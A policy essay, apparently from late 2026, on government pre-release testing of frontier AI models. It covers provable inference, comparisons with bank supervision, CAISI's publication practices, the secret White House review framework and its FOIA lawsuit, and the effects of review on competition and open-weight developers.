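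In November 2026 Anthropic and academic researchers released a prototype called FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the commitment, which covers about 16 million requests, takes 39 minutes. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes around 17 seconds. The main drawback is that proving an answer takes about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as producing it normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

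A regulator could demand proofs for a random sample of answers rather than for every one. Suppose a company secretly gave customers a different model for 1 percent of requests. If officials picked 300 answers at random and demanded proofs, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be about 95 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This would work only if the company could not predict which answers officials would pick and kept the records needed to prove them. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add only about 7 percent to the company's computing bill.

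Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. But a proof shows only which model gave an answer, not whether the model is safe, and it doesn't hide the testers' questions from the company running it. The team used a proof-checking program to verify the method, but can't promise that its paper, the verified version and the prototype's code match exactly.

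### The comparison with bank supervision

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments place inside banks. American bank examiners can look into nearly all of a bank's affairs, including its loan files and internal reports, and teams of them work with the largest banks all year. They publish very little, the Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for their reports, and a bank may not reveal its own safety rating. Banks can be frank with examiners because they know customers and rivals won't read what they say.

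Bank supervisors routinely handle commercial secrets, but secrecy can also hide their mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, which depositors didn't know about until the Federal Reserve published a review the following month. Secrets also leak. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs employee who had worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there, and Goldman later paid more than $80 million in penalties. An AI tester who goes to work for a developer could take a rival's secrets along, so a waiting period between such jobs would be sensible.

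The comparison fails most clearly on authority. Bank examiners get their power from the law, so a bank that dislikes their conclusions can't dismiss them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's reports can still be accurate and useful, and it disclosed Anthropic's redactions, but an evaluator that a company can dismiss lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A government could close much of the gap by placing its own officials inside developers under a law that guaranteed their right to stay.

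AI supervision should be stricter than bank supervision about copying and more open about conclusions. Bank supervisors keep quiet partly because bad news can cause a run that destroys a bank. An unflattering test result might drive away some of an AI company's customers, but it would not usually bring the company down within days, so there is less reason to hide it. Copying is a greater threat to an AI company than to a bank, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while copied loan files are only records of a bank's business.

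### Would a government store of secrets become a target?

An agency that tests models from every leading developer could hold more secrets worth stealing than any single company does. The Congressional Research Service has warned about this risk, which bank supervisors also face. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that hackers had been reading its staff's emails for more than a year. The emails included sensitive information about banks' finances, and some large banks reportedly stopped sending the agency certain data electronically.

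In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the company's technology. A model can be stolen from its developer even if the government never receives it, though each additional copy gives thieves another place to try. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the NSA and other agencies to help industry secure its data centers. A developer that gets good advice on stopping foreign spies may end up safer than if it had refused all contact with the government.

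The best protection is for the government to store as little as possible. For most tests, officials can use the model on the developer's computers and keep only the results and a fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint would let them recognize the same version later but would be useless to a thief. Officials would still hold reports of jailbreaks that the developer had not yet fixed. They could keep each company's reports in a separate system and delete the details needed to reproduce a jailbreak once its fix had passed a second test.

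Some classified tests may require a copy of the model inside a government facility, because officials can't take secret attack methods to an ordinary company office. The agency could keep that copy on machines with no outside connection, require two people to approve any transfer, and erase it on a fixed date with the developer's staff present. It should also have to tell the developer immediately about any suspected theft. A company can't replace stolen weights as it would a stolen password, but it could warn others and prepare for attackers who have its model without the safeguards.

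## Who may see the rules and results, and the effect on competition

Governments that test AI models also decide how much to disclose about their rules and results. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to both. The largest developers have at least seen the rules, so the secrecy affects competition as well as public accountability.

### What CAISI may publish

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story. The officials described the halt as a pause while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. CAISI could keep testing models and working with other agencies.

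The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold attack methods, but a model's score on a hacking test is of little use to an attacker. Rivalry within the administration may also have contributed to the instruction. Some officials thought the executive order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

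Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. His office published the letter as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the NSA's role in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers build on CAISI's work, and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

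CAISI was publishing again within weeks, but the only models it reported on were Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, and the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. NIST's list of CAISI publications also includes a report on GLM-5.3, draft guidance on measuring uplift, and advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that the center "has stopped publishing reports". Officials may have lifted the pause or exempted foreign models from it, but they don't appear to have announced either.

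American models appear in these reports only for comparison. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be on par with GPT-5.2 in overall ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. In the Kimi K3 report, UK AISI and CAISI gave average scores for the best American models without naming them. A hospital choosing between two American models could not learn from either report which one has better safeguards.

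The June instruction had a limited effect because CAISI's public reports were already mostly about Chinese models. The last detailed reports on American models date from 2024, when CAISI's predecessor and the British institute published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

CAISI has good reasons to keep its findings on unreleased American models confidential, but it could publish a summary after the developer fixes a problem. UK AISI named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its report on the July incident, so a government tester can publicly criticize American models and still work with their developers.

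The one-sided record also makes it harder for CAISI to look neutral. NIST says CAISI's duties include evaluating both American and "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A Chinese developer could reasonably ask whether CAISI would publish an equally critical report about an American competitor. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. That could make it harder for them to publish a result the White House disliked.

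### Who controls an independent review

Private evaluators have a similar dispute with developers over publishing their findings. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people who said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

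The companies worried that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators might take information to rivals. A company can let evaluators reach their own conclusions and still insist on removing technical secrets, but the same facts may be both secret and important to safety. Suppose a new training method made a model much better at hacking. Rivals would like to know the method, but readers may need to know about it to judge whether the next model will be more dangerous. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions, as METR's work at Anthropic has shown.

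Negotiators discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators. This might prevent theft, but staff would be less likely to speak frankly in front of a colleague, and the company could learn what the evaluators planned to test. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a rival at the same time. This seems more reasonable for individual evaluators than for whole organizations. If it applied to organizations, the few qualified ones would each depend heavily on one company, and nobody could easily compare developers.

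Reuters reported that the talks were changing quickly, so the final contracts may be less restrictive. A contract could limit redactions to a short list of subjects, such as code and the details of training methods, and let the evaluator state publicly when a redaction weakened the evidence. If the two sides disagreed about a redaction, someone who worked for neither could read the passage and decide. The developer would keep its technical secrets but could not remove a finding just because the finding was embarrassing.

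### Rules known only to selected companies

Most people affected by the August framework for reviewing unreleased models can't read it. At a briefing for companies that month, officials said they would not publish the framework but planned a public event to promote it later in August, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor.

By 9 September, more than 25 organizations had written to the White House asking it to release the framework. The nonprofits Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) lists signatories that rarely agree on technology policy, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories argued that the government has a responsibility to explain how it reviews powerful models, that Congress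 should be involved, and that secrecy could entrench the largest developers.

The signatories also thought openness would help the government achieve its own aims. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more public discussion would help the United States keep its lead over China, while a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that secrecy could make people suspect abuse and cronyism. Even a fair official would have trouble disproving such suspicions without disclosing the rules.

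### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework from four federal agencies on 7 August, and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, and how officials decide who gets early access to models. It does not ask for the classified benchmark or the thresholds.

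The complaint argues that Congress can't oversee a program it hasn't seen, and that a company excluded from the program can't learn why. It also contrasts the government's secrecy with the response to the Hugging Face break-in. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. But independent evaluators still can't tell whether the government's review would check for the same failure.

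Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement that month, yet the administration declined to produce key documents. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's index describes three kinds of record:

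| Record | Length | Reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, protection under another law, internal government communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Internal government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved "trusted partners", dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, protection under another law, confidential business information |

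The index shows that officials were approving partners for early access by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. The descriptions also refer to "a covered model", so officials have apparently treated at least one model as covered, though they have not named it.

The government's claim that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" is hard to reconcile with an official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The official told Axios that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. The national security exemption covers only properly classified records, so the government will have to explain whether it classified the framework later or the official was mistaken.

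The exemption for internal communications also seems unlikely to cover a finished document that officials showed to companies. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that this exemption protects advice given before a decision but not the "working law" an agency applies. The government could reply that a voluntary framework isn't law, or that the separate privilege for presidential communications protects the document. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments.

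### Would publishing the rules help attackers?

There is a serious case for keeping parts of the review secret. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that a published framework could show sophisticated adversaries what officials check and what they don't. If officials tested whether models could attack Windows but not industrial control systems, an attacker would know that the models' ability to attack those control systems had been examined less. A developer could also train its model to do well on the published tests without making it any safer.

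The coalition did not respond to this argument, according to The Next Web. The government can address most of the concern by publishing the review procedure and keeping the test contents secret. An attacker gains little from learning who conducts a review, when it starts, how long it lasts and how a developer can challenge a decision. The European Union has published detailed rules for its AI Office's inspections without revealing the test questions.

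The framework probably doesn't contain many test questions, because it is only seven pages long and the classified benchmark is separate. Officials could black out any sensitive details and release the rest. They told Protect Democracy that they could not reasonably separate any part for release, but it seems unlikely that every sentence in a document about procedure would help an attacker.

The names of trusted partners are more sensitive. A small utility with early access to a model that is exceptionally good at hacking could become a target for people trying to steal it. Customer lists also have commercial value. But the government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming the partners. Applicants would then know what security they needed, and a rejected company could check whether officials had followed their own rules.

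### How much delay would a review cause?

Publishing the rules would not answer all the objections about competition. There is evidence that officials have delayed a launch and treated companies unequally, and the review does not cover open-weight or foreign developers. The resulting gains and losses in business are unknown, and most of the other claims are predictions.

Delay matters because developers release models in quick succession. Google released four in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is about one every 12 days. At that rate, a 30-day review would span two or three releases.

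Google could still release four models in seven weeks if officials reviewed several at once, though each model would come out up to a month late. If officials could review only one at a time, the delays would add up. Suppose the first model was ready on day 0 and the fourth on day 49. Four full 30-day reviews in a row would end on day 120, making the fourth model 71 days late. The number of reviewers could therefore matter more than the length of each review. Some models might also fall below the threshold and need no review.

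Another way to judge the cost is to compare 30 days with the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A 30-day delay would use up about a third of that lead. Government tests earlier in the year suggested a longer lead. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives one such estimate, and CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with older American models provides two more:

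| Open-weight model and subject | Approximate lag | 30 days as a share of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall, December 2026 | 3 months | One-third |
| GLM-5.2, hacking, June 2026 | 4 months | One-quarter |
| GLM-5.2, overall, June 2026 | 6 months | One-sixth |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall, April 2026 | 8 months | One-eighth |

The estimates use different tests, which may explain part of the drop from eight months to three. A 30-day delay would shorten the lead by the full 30 days only if open-weight developers kept improving at the same speed. Developers that train on answers from the newest closed models would have to wait for those models too.

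A 30-day review may delay a launch by less than 30 days because it can overlap with the developer's own pre-launch tests. If officials receive the model when the company's final tests begin, the review adds 10 days to a 20-day test period and no time to a 30-day one. This overlap is possible only when the company can give officials a stable version early, and the August framework encourages companies to submit versions close to the planned release. A serious change late in testing might require both sides to start again.

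So far, the best-documented delay is the 13 days that OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that Google also gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, but does not report that this delayed its launch. Critics who assume that every model will be delayed by a month are therefore making a prediction, though a reasonable one if officials use the whole window and companies can't overlap the tests.

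If two governments each took 30 days to review a model, one after the other, a developer that wanted both reviews would wait 60 days instead of 30. The White House has dropped its demand to test models before UK AISI does, but other countries may want their own tests. Governments could share results or test at the same time, as the American and British institutes have done.

### Do the rules favor large companies?

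A review also takes money and staff time, and some of the expense is the same for a large company as for a small one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic outside audit would cost up to $600,000, which is 0.006 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion but 3 percent for one that takes in $20 million. The government's review may cost less because officials do the testing, but the company would still have to prepare the model, protect it and answer questions.

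Secret rules make these costs harder to control. The Next Web notes that developers who don't know the requirements have to guess what to build for. A large company can afford to keep lawyers and engineers in Washington for the whole review, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, but a startup may not have anyone to send.

Besides exempting small companies, the government could pay for testers' computing power or offer a standard agreement that doesn't need expensive lawyers. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a basic audit. The argument about fixed costs is sound, but the size of the effect is unknown. Nobody appears to have published figures on what a federal review costs developers or shown that one drove a startup out of the market.

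The evidence of unequal treatment is much stronger. Gold reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies, but Nolan cites a source who said only a handful attended the August briefing. Companies that missed it may decide not to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

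Unequal treatment can also come from officials' political preferences. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that any regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". It preferred that developers voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. Officials would then have no formal power to block a launch, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 shows that they can delay one even when review is voluntary. Written criteria, equal deadlines and a right to appeal would protect companies better than calling the review voluntary.

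Early access also affects customers. If one software company receives a powerful model a month before its rival, it can find and repair flaws in its own products first. Protect Democracy argues that independent and open-source programmers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. The government told the plaintiffs in the court case that the partner names came from AI companies' confidential customer lists. If so, officials may mostly be approving customers the developers already chose. That would make government favoritism less likely but would still favor businesses with existing contracts.

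### Will customers want "government-approved" models?

Smaller developers also fear that customers will treat a federal review as a seal of approval. A bank's security chief might choose a reviewed model because that choice would be easier to defend after an attack. If unreviewed competitors lost sales even though their models were just as safe, the review would distort the market.

The review gives customers little basis for confidence in a model, since it has no pass mark and its results are secret. The government could also forbid companies from advertising participation as an endorsement. There is no public evidence yet that buyers choose models because they have been reviewed, but that risk would grow if agencies started requiring reviewed models in their contracts.

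A review might also affect lawsuits. The Cato Institute asks whether a developer would still be liable for damage if it had made a false safety claim and the government had approved the model. A court might treat the review as evidence that the developer was careful. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by stating that a review does not protect a developer from liability, especially when the developer misled the testers.

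Open-weight developers face this problem more acutely because the framework excludes their models. The exclusion saves them the time and cost of a review, which may help them catch up with the leaders. But it could also push customers toward reviewed closed models, as Nolan notes.

If officials go ahead with the extension they were considering in August, they could let these companies take part voluntarily under the same published terms as everyone else. The exclusion is well documented, but it isn't clear whether it has helped or hurt open-weight developers overall.

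### Testers with ties to rivals

A tester who has worked for one developer may know people there or hope to return. If that person later tests a rival's model, the rival has reason to worry about bias and leaks. But excluding everyone with industry experience could leave a government with independent testers who can't do the work.

Testers should disclose their financial interests and recent employers, and those with a direct conflict of interest should not work on the review. Reuters' account shows that companies take the danger of leaks seriously, but it does not identify an evaluator who passed secrets to a competitor. No public evidence shows that AI testing has led to such leaks, though it could.

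Ties to the company under review can be just as harmful. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead of auditors whom developers choose. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a financial reason to examine the model carefully and charge more when safeguards are weak.

Insurance would work best for accidents that happen often enough for insurers to estimate their cost. Insurers have little data on AI catastrophes, and the damage could exceed what any of them can pay. They would also need confidential information from several rival companies about their models, so insurance would not remove the need for rules on leaks. The government could instead choose auditors from an approved list, assign them to companies, and pay them from a common industry fund.

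### Foreign developers who face no review

American developers object that a review slows them down while Chinese competitors can release models freely. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that restrictions on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell alternatives abroad. A customer in Brazil who can't get a new American model, for example, may choose a Chinese one.

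The law treats Chinese developers differently, but they still face checks. China requires a content test for many public services, the EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer models there, and CAISI tests Chinese models, usually after release. A quick test like the one of Kimi K3 can warn customers and help defenders prepare, but it can't make the developer delay a launch.

Some foreign developers also delay releases voluntarily. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while approved security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That delay was about as long as the documented delay to GPT-5.6, but Z.ai itself decided when the evaluation was over and could have published the weights immediately.

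The United States could require foreign companies to submit models before selling them to American customers. That would put American and foreign developers on more equal terms in the American market, but it would not affect sales in other countries or stop people from downloading weights published abroad. An agreement with China to test the most dangerous models before release would address more of the problem, if each country could verify the other's compliance. Until then, a short review that runs alongside the developer's own tests would limit the advantage that American rules give foreign competitors. No one has published an estimate of how many customers American developers have lost to Chinese ones because of a government review.
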